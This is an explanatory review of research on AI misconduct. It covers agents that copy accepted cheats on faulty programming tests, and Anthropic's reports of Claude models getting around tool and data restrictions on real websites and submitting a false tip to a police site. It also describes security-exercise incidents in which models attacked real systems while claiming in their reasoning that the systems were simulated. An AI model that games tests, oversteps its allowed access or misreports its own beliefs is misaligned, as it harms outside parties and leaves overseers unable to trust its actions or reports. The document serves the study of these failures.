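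Models therefore seem to treat acceptance as permission. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. But an example also shows an agent how to cheat. Among agents working alone, showing them a cheat that worked, without saying who wrote it, raised the number who cheated from 4 out of 60 to 12. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats still cheated.

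Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had no label, but 82% did if it labelled the cheat as accepted. When the code had no labels, a second warning removed nearly all the remaining cheating.

The habit sometimes carried over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second, so a bad example can have a strong effect that doesn't last.

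Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Claude models in general resist such pressure, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also tested only programming problems with a single faulty test.

Vaid compares the results with research on people, who are more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it with approval. A model could have learned this tendency from human writing, or it could be copying a solution it found in the prompt, which language models readily do. The study did not test base models, so it can't show where the tendency came from. Still, the results show that testing an agent alone can give a misleading picture of how firmly it follows a rule.

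### Misconduct on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. In some, it got around restrictions on data or on its own tools. In others, it exploited a software flaw or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

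Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website, Claude submitted a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The false tip fits this description less well, since no restriction seems to have blocked Claude. Claude may not have treated a practice task on a real website as having real consequences.

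In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything it could reach was simulated.

Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. Its researchers then restarted the model from different points in the exercise and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

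The models did not all behave alike. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the exercise as permission to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. This suggests that permission affected its behaviour, although it had not checked whether it had any.

Incident reports can't show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents of comparable severity, but in most of them the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar. In simulated versions of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those rates apply to a situation designed to provoke the behaviour, not to ordinary use.

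### Imitation and reinforcement learning as causes

Many characters in human writing find a way around an obstacle, and writers often praise them for it. A model could learn persistence by imitating these characters, but reinforcement learning that rewards only success could also encourage it, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which cause produced it.

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training records for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. The same kind of reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the training tasks did not directly reward it. The model may have learned it earlier, from pretraining or from example answers, some of which could have come from older models. A steady average could also hide an increase on some tasks and a decrease on others.

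Adding more reinforcement learning tasks designed to teach good conduct made biased reasoning less common in a separate test. Later training can therefore weaken the tendency, but this result doesn't show where the tendency came from, because the same training might work whatever the source.

Researchers could separate the causes by giving the same tasks to copies of a model saved before and after each training stage, as Bhatia and colleagues did with political questions. This comparison would be harder for agents, because base models are poor at long tasks with tools. A model that rarely got around restrictions before reinforcement learning might have tended to comply with them, or it might have lacked the skill to get past them.
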